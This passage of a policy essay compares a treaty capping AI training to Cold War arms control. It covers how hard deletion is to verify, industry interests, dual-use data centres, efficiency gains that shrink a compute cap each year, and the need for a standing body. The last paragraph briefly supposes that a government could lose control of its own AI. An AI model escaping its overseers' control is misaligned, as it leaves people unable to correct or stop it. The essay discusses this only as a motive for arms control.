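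Inspectors can verify the destruction of a weapon much more easily than the deletion of an AI model. They can watch a missile being cut up or mustard agent being burned and know that it is gone, but a government that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy. A treaty can therefore limit the training of new models far more reliably than it can remove existing ones. This is one reason a leading state might want an early agreement and a trailing state might want to wait.

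Private companies own most of the data centres and would want to protect their methods, but this is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Chemical companies had trade secrets too, and they helped write inspection rules they could accept. However, they had already decided that they didn't want to make poison gas, whereas AI companies would have to accept limits on their main product. Governments also hope that AI will bring economic growth, so a cap would probably cost them more than giving up chemical weapons did.

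Dual use is a more serious problem. A cap on training would have to leave most data centres running for customers, so inspectors would have to find forbidden work among a much larger amount of permitted work. In that respect AI is closer to the vaccine plants that made the Biological Weapons Convention so hard to verify than to the missile silos covered by SALT. Dual use also affects countries without frontier models. Pakistan's complaint about being denied technology resembles one that the NPT's negotiators answered by promising members help with peaceful nuclear energy. An AI agreement that offered nothing similar to countries without frontier models would probably struggle to recruit them.

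The speed of change may be the biggest difference between AI agreements and missile treaties. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models up to 2023. After two years, a training run capped at 100 units of computing would produce what once took 900. To hold ability steady, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 11. A limit on missile launchers can stay the same for decades, but this cap would have to fall every year. The two governments would need a body that met often, could change the cap, and had more authority than the Standing Consultative Commission had.

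The comparison with Cold War arms control may be too pessimistic in one respect. American and Soviet leaders worried about accidents, but they mainly feared each other's missiles. A government that believes it could lose control of its own AI has a reason to limit it even when nobody is checking. The public record doesn't show whether the American or Chinese government believes this strongly enough to give anything up.
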